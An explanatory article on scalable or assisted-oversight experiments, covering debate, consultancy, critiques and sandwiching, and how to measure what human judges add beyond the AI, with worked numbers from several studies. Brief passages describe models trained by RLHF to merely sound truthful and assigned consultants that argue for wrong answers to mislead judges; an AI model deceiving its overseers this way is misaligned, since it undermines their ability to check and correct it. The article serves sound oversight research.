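# Separating human contribution from AI contribution in assisted-oversight experiments

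## What is an assisted-oversight experiment, and why is its result hard to attribute?

An assisted-oversight experiment measures how accurately a person can judge an AI system's output when an AI helps by supplying arguments, criticism or evidence. Researchers use questions whose answers they already know, so they can mark each verdict right or wrong. The main result is usually the share of verdicts that are right. Both the person and the AI contribute to that result, and it is hard to tell how much the person contributed.

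### Why people get AI help to judge AI

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they liked. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true from false, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run.

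Scalable oversight refers to both this problem and the attempts to solve it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably in a way that keeps working after they reach broadly human-level performance. Some researchers prefer "amplified oversight" because, as *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) explains, "scalable" can also suggest checking a very large number of outputs, whereas the problem here is that each output is hard to check.

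The case for using an AI to help judge an AI, which can seem circular, assumes that judging the help is easier than judging the original work. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) states this assumption explicitly. For example, a programmer who would never have found a bug may be able to confirm it quickly once someone points to the line.

### One trial from start to finish

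Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on scientific and technological developments that few non-specialists know about. In one item, on supersonic aircraft, the judge saw two statements about United States policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it was mostly about exploratory research. The judge chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in writing, each defending one statement, for three rounds with about 100 words per turn. After the debate, the judge chose again and gave a second confidence rating, and the researchers compared the choice with the known answer.

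The first choice records what the judge believed before reading anything the AI wrote. Without it, a correct verdict might only mean that the judge already knew about Concorde.

Michael and colleagues controlled prior knowledge in another way. Their questions were about science fiction stories that the judge had not read, while the debaters had the full text and could show the judge short verified quotations. (In the main experiment people, many of them from New York University's debate team, played the part of the AI.) The judges began close to even odds, between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates. After each round the judge restated a probability for each answer, then either stopped or paid a small penalty to hear more. The score was

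score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and stops at 80% on the right answer scores about −0.42. If the 80% was on the wrong answer, the score is about −2.42. The best possible score is zero, and the rule rewards judges for reporting what they really believe.

### Five designs

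In a **debate**, two AI debaters argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them, as in the aircraft trial. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a debater facing a capable opponent would do best by being honest.

In **assigned consultancy**, one AI argues without an opponent for an answer that the researchers give it, which is right in half of the cases, and the judge can question it. In the aircraft case, a coin toss would decide whether the consultant had to defend the restricted market or the exploratory research. Michael and colleagues introduced the design as a comparison for debate and meant it as a worst case of RLHF, with an expert who actively misleads half of the time. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge got as much argument per round as in a debate.

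**Open consultancy** lets the one AI argue for the answer it prefers. Here the model would decide what American policy had been, then argue for that answer to the judge. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that debate researchers should use this as their baseline instead of the coin toss. Open consultancy is also closer to ordinary use. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy, and nobody tells an ordinary chatbot to defend the wrong side.

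The choice between the two consultancies has a large effect on what a score means. Take a judge who simply believes whatever the consultant argues. In assigned consultancy this judge scores 50%, and the experiment exposes the habit. In open consultancy the same judge scores whatever the AI scores. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that their consultant model picked the right answer on 88% of questions that came with a source text, 84% of questions without one and 71% of questions that included images. A judge could therefore have reached 88% on the first group without weighing a single argument. (Their judges were themselves language models, standing in for people, so the study measures no human contribution at all.)

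A **critique** is an AI-written list of faults in an output, shown to a human reviewer. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a model said a story about a "King Steve" was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it was set in a video game. The reviewer can check this against the story's last line, which names Minecraft.

In **sandwiching**, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model check the result at the end. The non-experts can be given any of the kinds of help above. In Bowman and colleagues' example, people without clinical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model, with no access to doctors or medical literature, and clinicians then assess how well they did. Their own experiment used an answer key instead of experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi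 and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to website specifications, although simulated users played most of the non-experts.

### The same score from three different judges

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A judge sees each answer and any accompanying argument, gives a final verdict, and also gets 80 right. At least three quite different kinds of judge could produce that score.

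| What the judge does | AI right, verdict right | AI right, verdict wrong | AI wrong, verdict right | AI wrong, verdict wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the AI every time | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Corrects 10 AI errors and overturns 10 right answers | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Ignores the AI and is right on 80 alone | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80 |

(The last row assumes that the judge's mistakes fall independently of the AI's.)

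The marginal human contribution, meaning the assisted judge's accuracy minus the AI's accuracy on the same items, is zero in every row. In the first row, removing the judge would leave all 100 verdicts the same. In the second row, the judge changed 20 verdicts, correcting ten errors and spoiling ten right answers. Whether such a judge is worth having depends on which answers changed, which accuracy doesn't measure. If the corrected errors were security holes and the spoiled answers were matters of style, most people would want that judge. In the third row, the AI could be removed instead.

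The second and third judges are also hard to tell apart from their final verdicts, since both sometimes disagree with the AI and are sometimes right to. To distinguish them, we need to know the answer each would have given unaided. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, therefore record whether the person's own judgment, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right, which gives eight possible patterns for each item. "Corrective overriding" means the person was right and prevailed over a wrong AI, while "detrimental overriding" means the person was wrong and prevailed over a right one. In a rarer pattern, both began wrong but the final decision was right. This might happen when an AI's bad argument includes a quotation that reveals the true answer to the judge.

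### Three questions that studies often merge

To test whether AI helps the human, a researcher compares assisted judges with people working alone. Assisted judges can score higher without using any judgment of their own. For example, if the judge in the first row of the table would have scored 60 unaided, the AI "helped" by 20 points, even though the judge only agreed with it.

Testing whether the human improves on the AI requires a comparison with the AI alone, which most studies of human–AI work leave out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and among those, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the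 AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations on average. The papers cover writing and other creative work as well as judging, results varied widely between experiments, and the 171 may not be typical of the rest. Even so, a reader who saw only the comparison with people alone would get a much more favorable impression of what the people had added.

It used to be easier to get a yes to this second question. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues gave people exam questions from many specialised subjects. People averaged 57% unaided and 75% when they could chat with a model, which reached 66% alone in its best setting. (The researchers excluded one participant who scored 84% unaided, reasoning that sandwiching needs people who know less than the model can offer.) Jain and colleagues later built an AI fact-checker that judged sentences from Gemini, Google's language model, with 87.7% accuracy, while individual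 human raters averaged 75.1%. With practice, the raters reached 82.7% in a later round, which was still below the fact-checker's accuracy.

When the AI is that much more accurate than the human, there are fewer errors left to catch, about 12 in every 100 sentences, and around seven right answers to spoil for each error. Disagreement also becomes a less reliable sign that the AI is wrong. Jain and colleagues scored each sentence as either accurate or inaccurate, so whenever a rater and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right, and given the gap in accuracy it was more often the AI. A rater who overrode the AI at every disagreement would therefore make the result less accurate than the AI's answers alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a 2026 review, reports a similar finding from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team, that human involvement frequently reduced performance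 where the AI was already superior.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) found that people gained more from AI help when the AI was stronger than they were, which we would expect even if they were only copying it. A better model can therefore make an assisted-oversight result look more impressive while leaving the human less to do. Models have also started to outperform people as judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 after reading debates and were right 70.1% of the time. Language models prompted with human personas did significantly better.

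Comparing total scores cannot show whether the human exercised judgment at all. The first row of the table could describe a careful reader who checked every answer and missed all 20 errors, or someone who never read past the AI's conclusion and was rubber-stamping, meaning they would have approved whatever the AI proposed. AISI lists both ignoring the AI's help out of overconfidence and following it slavishly as open research problems.

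Even an attentive judge may have good reason to defer. A reply to Roger's post raised the concern that judges in open consultancy would defer too early once the model became reasonably trustworthy. With the numbers above, if the judge can't tell which 80 of the AI's 100 answers are right, agreeing every time is the best available strategy. An experiment that rewards accuracy would then reward the judge for agreeing without evaluating the answers.

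## What must the assisted judge be compared with?

A complete experiment has four arms, all using the same items: people working alone, the AI working alone, people working with the AI, and a fixed rule that combines answers the people and the AI gave separately. Most researchers leave out the AI-only arm, so few run all four.

### People working alone

The human-alone arm shows how well judges do without AI help. Researchers need this baseline to tell whether the AI made the judges' decisions better or worse.

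The people in this arm should come from the same pool as the assisted judges and get the same documents, time, training and pay. Documents need special care. In the story debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges could not read the story, so a judge without debaters could only have guessed. Any accurate quotation from the story looks like powerful assistance against that 50% baseline, so the gap between the arms measures access to the text as well as the quality of the arguments.

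Some researchers have each person answer alone first and then again with the AI. This gives each judge a personal baseline but also a second look at the problem, and people sometimes correct themselves without help. In the experiment behind *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), the AI always came second. The researchers checked this order and concluded that it did not explain their main results and, if anything, made the AI's benefit look slightly too small.

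### The AI working alone, at full strength

The AI-alone arm is usually the cheapest of the four, since it only requires running the model on the same items. It is also easy to get wrong, because the system tested in this arm can be much weaker than the one people used.

Suppose people using a chatbot with web search get 82% of questions right, and the researchers report 70% for the AI alone. If the 70% came from a single answer without search, the 12-point difference includes the benefit of search as well as anything the people added. It also includes the benefit of extra attempts, because the model works on the question again each time a person asks "are you sure?" If the same chatbot could search the web, draw ten answers and pick the most common one, it might score 80% without human help, and the people would have added 2 points.

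The AI-alone arm needs the same model, the same tools and documents, and at least as many samples as the model got in the assisted sessions. Researchers should test prompts for it on separate items and use the best one. Bowman and colleagues did something similar when they compared their participants with the model's best setting. But if the AI-alone arm uses a newer model than the judges had, it may be too strong a baseline, and the comparison will understate what the judges added to the model they worked with.

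What counts as the AI's own answer depends on the design. In a debate, the AI argues for both sides, so researchers have to prompt the model separately for its own answer. In open consultancy, the consultant's choice is already the AI-alone answer, which makes open consultancy a demanding baseline. For critiques, the AI-alone answer is the critic's findings with no human reviewer.

### Three differences between the arms

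Write H for the accuracy of people alone, A for the AI alone and T for people with the AI. Then:

improvement over the human = T − H

marginal human contribution = T − A

complementarity gain = T − max(H, A)

Complementarity exists when the complementarity gain is above zero. This gain equals the marginal human contribution if the AI is the stronger party, and the improvement over the human if the human is stronger.

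Researchers most often report the assisted judge's improvement over the unaided human, but the human's contribution can't be inferred from it. If judges copy the AI every time, the improvement is the AI's score minus the unaided human's, A − H. A researcher could increase it by recruiting less able people, even though they would contribute no more to the result.

Two real experiments show how much the three measures can differ. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses a set of tasks for which Cabrera and colleagues used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake in one task and classified pictures of birds in another. The third row of the table is an invented case. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

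| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Assisted | Improvement over the human | Marginal human contribution | Complementarity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Bird pictures | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +17 | +9 |
| Invented example | 60 | 80 | 85 | +25 | +5 | +5 |

AI assistance improved human accuracy more on the hotel task than on the bird task. But the AI alone judged hotel reviews more accurately than people working with it, while on the bird task, adding people raised accuracy by 17 points over the AI alone. To explain the difference, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The experiments did not test this hypothesis directly.

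### Dividing the credit

The invented example also shows why "how much did the human contribute?" has more than one reasonable answer. Suppose each question has two options, so guessing scores 50%. The human and the AI together score 85%, which is 35 points above guessing. How many of those 35 points should be credited to each?

How much credit the human and the AI each get depends on which we add first. If we add the human first, accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, and adding the AI raises it to 85%, so the human gets 10 points and the AI gets 25. If we add the AI first, accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, and adding the human raises it to 85%, so the human gets 5 points and the AI gets 30. The split changes because their knowledge partly overlaps, and whichever is added first gets the credit for the overlap.

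The Shapley value, a method from game theory, takes the average over both orders. Writing c for the accuracy of guessing:

human's share = ½ × [(H − c) + (T − A)] = ½ × (10 + 5) = 7.5 points

AI's share = ½ × [(A − c) + (T − H)] = ½ × (30 + 25) = 27.5 points

The shares add up to the full 35 points, so they are suitable for dividing credit between two parties who both took part, but they are a poor guide to whether one of the parties should be there. The relevant figures for that decision are the marginal contributions, which are the points lost by removing each party: 5 for the human and 25 for the AI.

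The difference matters for oversight because a judge can earn Shapley credit without judging anything. If the person in the example had copied the AI on every item, the assisted score would be 80 and the person's share would be ½ × (10 + 0) = 5 points. All of that credit comes from the person's ability to beat guessing when working alone, which they never used in the assisted condition. On the fake hotel reviews, if guessing scores 50%, the human share is half a point, even though the people lowered the AI's accuracy by four points.

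### A fixed rule in place of a conversation

A positive marginal human contribution does not show how the person contributed. People and AI make partly different mistakes, so combining their answers with a formula can improve accuracy even if neither sees the other's answer.

Return to the human who scores 60% and the AI that scores 80%. Suppose the human feels certain about a fifth of the items and is right on 95% of those, while the AI is right on 80% of both kinds of item. A rule could use the human's answer on that fifth and the AI's answer everywhere else:

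0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 80% = 83%

The human has added 3 points without reading a word of the AI's reasoning. If people who talk to the AI reach 85%, the conversation accounts for 2 of their 5 points. If they reach only 82%, the conversation was worse than no contact at all, even though both their marginal contribution and the complementarity gain are positive. A study without this mechanical arm could not detect that. (The researchers must settle the rule on other items first. A rule tuned on the test items will look better than it is.)

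The mechanical arm, which combines independent human and AI judgments statistically, is often hard to beat. This method has a good record of producing complementarity, according to Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. People who see the AI's answer and combine it with their own judgment in their heads have a much worse record. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* summarises one example, a study of several hundred radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those who could consult it did about as well on average as those who couldn't. They made two errors that a formula can correct. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they counted some evidence twice because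 they didn't allow for how often they and the AI were reading the same information.

### What happened in 106 experiments

The largest early attempt to measure complementarity is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and accepted only those that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Most of the AI systems were older classifiers and prediction tools rather than language models, and in more than 95% of cases a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

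They used Hedges' g to put accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
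| Combination against the better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were stronger than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Judging an AI's answer is a decision task, and scalable oversight is mainly about cases where the AI is stronger. The rows for decision tasks and for cases where the AI is stronger are both negative. The result for creative work rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although it differs from the result for decisions by a statistically significant amount.

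Where the AI was stronger than people, people working with the AI beat people alone by 0.74, more than the average over all the experiments. So AI help looked most impressive in the same conditions where people lowered the AI's performance the most.

Comparing a combination of person and AI with whichever of the two scored higher alone makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. Both scores contain some luck, and the higher one is more likely to have been raised by it. This bias is largest when the person and the AI are about equally good. It can't explain much of a gap as large as −0.54, where one party was usually well ahead.

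The average also appears to depend on when and how the experiments were run. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro's team looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, with no clear effect in either direction. The loss returned in the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which used almost entirely new studies. Eight of the 54 experiments behind that result were statistical outliers, and without them the loss shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20. There was also more complementarity in the newer data where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the team treats this as a lead for future experiments, not as evidence that dividing the work causes the gain.

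Berger and colleagues think the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most participants had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. The typical experiment lasted one session with about 30 items, and nobody told participants whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included this feedback. When the AI also explained its answers, studies with feedback averaged +0.30 and studies without it averaged −0.31. The positive figure comes from 24 effect sizes, its interval includes zero, and no experiment had assigned feedback at random.

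The argument is plausible, but it helps oversight only in some cases, because feedback requires someone who knows the right answer, and for the hardest oversight problems nobody does. Judges could still practise on questions with known answers, provided that the AI makes similar mistakes on the questions that matter.

People can complement a stronger AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 71% alone and outperformed the average person, but people working with it did better still. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, scored 39% alone, but most of the gap between the two models disappeared when people used them. The researchers also tested whether people were simply substituting the AI's answers for their own, and found that the final answers did not follow the AI's closely enough to fit that explanation.

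### When nobody can see whether the decision was right

All these comparisons assume an answer key. Outside the laboratory, the decision often prevents us from learning the right answer. For example, if a judge releases a defendant, we find out whether they return to court, but if the judge demands money first, we never find out what they would have done had they been released without paying. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

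Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked out how to compare the arms anyway. They applied their method to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a first hearing chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit. The AI, called the Public Safety Assessment, is simple. It uses nine facts about an arrestee's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

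The trial gave the judge this recommendation in a random half of cases and withheld it in the rest. The judge knew which cases came with a recommendation, but the arrestee did not. The method needs this blinding because the recommendation must affect the arrestee's behaviour only by changing the judge's decision. The method also assumes that advice in one case doesn't influence the judge in the next. To make that assumption more credible, the researchers used only first arrests, which left 1,891 cases.

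They count a decision as wrong in two situations. Either the judge releases someone who then misbehaves, or the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have behaved well if released. The first kind of error is visible and the second isn't. But because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, the share of people who would behave well if released should be the same in both groups. Every such person either goes free, where researchers can count them, or gets unnecessary cash bail. If one group has more well-behaved people going free, it must have correspondingly fewer unnecessary bail decisions:

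change in unnecessary bail = well-behaved releases without the AI − well-behaved releases with the AI

Suppose that, out of every 100 arrestees, 60 go free and behave well when the judge works alone, and 63 do so when the judge sees the recommendation. The recommendation has then prevented three unnecessary bail decisions per 100. We know this without knowing how many remain. The same reasoning gives the difference in total errors between the human-alone and assisted arms, even though we don't know the total in either arm.

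The AI-alone arm is harder to obtain, since no court let the formula decide. The researchers could still calculate the formula's recommendation for every case and compare it with what the judge did. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report this comparison for the 943 cases in which the judge decided without seeing the recommendation.

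| Formula recommends | Judge decides | Cases | What this reveals about the formula against the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | Same decision, so no difference |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | Same decision, so no difference |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | The person's behaviour shows who was right |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | Unknown |

Only the 89 cases in the last row are uncertain. The researchers calculate the difference between the AI alone and the judge twice, once with the assumptions about the unseen outcomes that most favour the AI and once with those that least favour it. They use what they observed in both halves of the trial to narrow the range between the two results, and the true difference lies within that range. When the judge and the AI agree often, the range is narrow enough to be useful. The same method works for any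 AI whose recommendation researchers can compute afterwards, including one that the court never used.

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not make the judge measurably more accurate. The formula alone did worse than the judge because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. Its total error rate for violent crime was also significantly higher. Given the same facts, Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge.

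The improvement over the human was close to zero, and the marginal human contribution was positive, at least for violent crime. Someone who compared only the judge's performance with and without the AI would have concluded that the AI was useless and learned nothing about the judge.

The strength of this conclusion depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judge over the formula once an unnecessary bail decision counts at least 1.63 times as much as a wrong release. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. The evidence did not favour the formula at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The data came from an unfinished trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues offer the results as an illustration of the method, so I would treat the precise ratios as only illustrative.

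### Default judgments, where the AI was stronger

Court review of debt claims shows almost the reverse pattern. When a debt collector sues and the defendant never responds, a court can grant a default judgment, but its staff should first check that the claim meets a list of legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to build an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and links its reasons to passages in the case files.

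Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, which produced 204 case reviews in each arm. Three research assistants labelled each case independently, and the majority label became the answer key. The last column of the table, calculated from the number of real defects, shows the accuracy of someone who approves everything without opening the file.

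| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
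| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

Across the seven requirements, the assistant raised the students' accuracy by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and they worked about a quarter faster. Both differences are statistically significant. The students' marginal contribution over the AI was about one point. They were more accurate than the AI on six requirements and less accurate on one, and Worledge and colleagues did not find the students' advantage statistically significant. On a single requirement, one percentage point is about two of the 204 case reviews, so a few doubtful labels in the answer key could matter.

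The paper also reports an "amplification" figure, which divides the students' improvement by the gap between the AI and the students alone. For proof of agreement, a three-point improvement divided by a one-point gap gives 3.00, which makes the collaboration sound remarkable. It is plainer to subtract the AI's accuracy from that of the assisted students, which gives a difference of two points.

The students caught most of the AI's mistakes, which is some evidence that they were judging for themselves. However, they also accepted some wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students had reviewed correctly.

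The last column shows that approving everything scores about 94% on average, the same as the assisted students and better than the AI, because most claims met most requirements. But it would have missed all 89 defects in the sample. From the published rates, the unaided students found 67 defects and the assisted students 75, while wrongful rejections fell from roughly 145 to roughly 75 with assistance. When errors are rare, researchers therefore need to include this baseline too, and to count missed defects separately from false alarms.

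The human-alone arm was also a stronger baseline than the court's actual practice. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's own attorneys average about four minutes. The researchers audited 92 real requests and found that six had defects serious enough to block a judgment. The court had granted all six. An assisted reviewer might therefore improve on current practice by more than the experiment found. The marginal human contribution could be larger or smaller than in the experiment, because a hurried reviewer has less time both to catch the AI's mistakes and to overrule it when it is right.

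## Can a team beat both its members without any checking of the AI?

A fixed rule can combine a person's answers with an AI's and beat both, without the person reading any of the AI's reasoning. People who work with an AI directly can do much the same in their heads, by answering the questions they know and copying the AI's answers to the rest. This changes how we should interpret one of the best-known results in scalable oversight, in which people chatting with a language model did better than the model and better than they had done by themselves.

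### The 2022 chat experiment

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU is a collection of exam questions from many school, university and professional subjects. QuALITY asks about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the researchers allowed five minutes per question. The assistant, a language model from Anthropic with 52 billion parameters, received the whole story for QuALITY questions. People could question it however they liked and could reset the conversation.

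Five people worked on each set, but the results leave out the best unaided scorer in each group. On QuALITY, this person got 89%, while the other four averaged 49%. The remaining four answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Arm | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, combined by a confidence-weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
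| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, combined by the same vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The marginal human contribution was about ten points on both tasks, even when measured against the model's best setting. Bowman and colleagues explained it mainly through the participants' notes, which describe a lot of cross-examination. On MMLU, people asked the model for definitions and single facts before asking for an answer. They asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation between questions. They learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and then searched the story for it.

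The researchers were cautious about how far this result extends. They revealed the right answer after every question, which nobody could do for a problem beyond human experts. People also accepted some false claims that were stated confidently. When the combined vote on MMLU reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

The arms don't match perfectly either. The model was scored on the full question sets, while a human score comes from a sample of 100 questions, so chance could easily move it by a few points. That is probably too little to explain a ten-point gap. A bigger problem is that people answered different questions with and without the model, so we can't tell which of the assisted questions they could have answered alone.

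### Longer chats, worse answers

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation bias*. They also had transcripts from a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model. On MMLU, people did worse when they questioned the model for longer, which is the opposite of what we might expect if cross-examination produced the gain. The table shows the average number of messages people sent before giving a right or a wrong answer.

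| Questions | Before a right answer | Before a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

Both differences are statistically significant on MMLU, but neither is on QuALITY. On MMLU, each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer in the original data and 15% lower odds in the replication. People who reset the conversation at least once also did worse. In the version published at AAAI in 2026, Recchia and colleagues add that accuracy in the original MMLU data was highest when people sent no messages.

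They suggest that many participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. They argue that this strategy would have been little use on QuALITY, because nobody had time to read the story.

The turn counts alone don't establish this. Hard questions take longer to discuss and produce more mistakes, so long chats and wrong answers will go together even among people who check everything. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Careful participants send three messages on each easy question and get 90% right, and send seven on each hard one and get 60% right. They would then average 4.6 messages before a right answer and 6.2 before a wrong one. Those averages look much like the MMLU data, even though these hypothetical participants never defer and every message may have helped them.

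The rule also predicts less conversation than took place. A person who knows the answer needs no messages, and a person who wants to copy the model needs about one. Participants sent four or five on average and reset the conversation about twice per MMLU question. They were doing more than asking once and copying, although a person can still defer to the model after a long chat.

Harder questions don't make everyone chat longer. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited people online to answer 396 MMLU questions with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. In their pilots, most people found the college mathematics too hard and tended to take the model's first answer without much discussion. In such a group, the hardest questions would produce some of the shortest chats. Bowman's participants wrote pages of notes about their methods, so they may have been more persistent,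 but we don't know how they reacted to the hardest questions.

A better test would compare people who answered the same question, which would remove most of the effect of difficulty. All four of Bowman's participants on each task worked through the same questions, so it should be possible to check whether those with shorter chats were more often right on a given question. The published reanalysis doesn't include this comparison.

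Knowing what each person would have answered unaided would help even more. Chang and colleagues recorded this for participants who had to try each question before opening the chat. With the AI's help, these people corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. People who keep the answers they know and take the rest from the AI would produce this pattern, but so would people who check the AI's reasoning well.

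I think the high accuracy of people who sent no messages is fair evidence for the first half of the rule, because they must have relied on their own knowledge or guessed. The evidence that participants deferred to the AI on everything else is much weaker.

### How much the rule can achieve

Even if nobody followed the rule exactly, it is a useful model of what a team can do without any checking. Suppose every question has two options. The person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and has to guess the rest when working alone. The AI is right on 75% of all questions and is no more accurate on the ones the person knows than on the others.

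person alone = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65%

AI alone = 75%

team = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5%

The complementarity gain is 7.5 points, although the person has read nothing except the AI's final answers. The whole gain comes from questions that the person knows and the AI gets wrong:

gain over the AI = share of questions the person knows × the AI's error rate on them

Here that is 0.30 × 0.25, or 7.5 points. In the next table, the person's knowledge stays the same in every row and only the AI improves.

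| AI alone | Team | Gain over the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 82.5% | 7.5 points |
| 90% | 93.0% | 3.0 points |
| 95% | 96.5% | 1.5 points |
| 98% | 98.6% | 0.6 points |

When the AI is right 98% of the time, the person changes the outcome on fewer than one question in 100. The person also lets through every AI error on questions whose answers they don't know. Those make up 70% of the AI's errors in each row, and they are the kind that scalable oversight is mainly meant to catch.

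Real people are sometimes wrong even when they feel sure. If the person is right on only 95% of the questions they feel sure about, the gain becomes 0.30 × (95% − the AI's accuracy). With the 75% AI, the team gains 6 points. With the 98% AI, it loses 0.9 points, because the person's confident answers are less reliable than the AI answers they replace. The same rule could therefore go from helping a team to hurting it as the AI improves.

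We can try the same arithmetic on Bowman's results. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score of 57.2% on MMLU is what people would get if they knew about 43% of the answers and guessed the others. If they deferred on those others to a model that is right 57.2% of the time, the team would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 57.2% ≈ 75.6%

The observed accuracy was 75.4%. If people could have gotten the model's best accuracy of 65.6% whenever they deferred to it, the prediction would be about 80%, higher than observed. The rule is therefore enough to produce the whole MMLU gain without any cross-examination.

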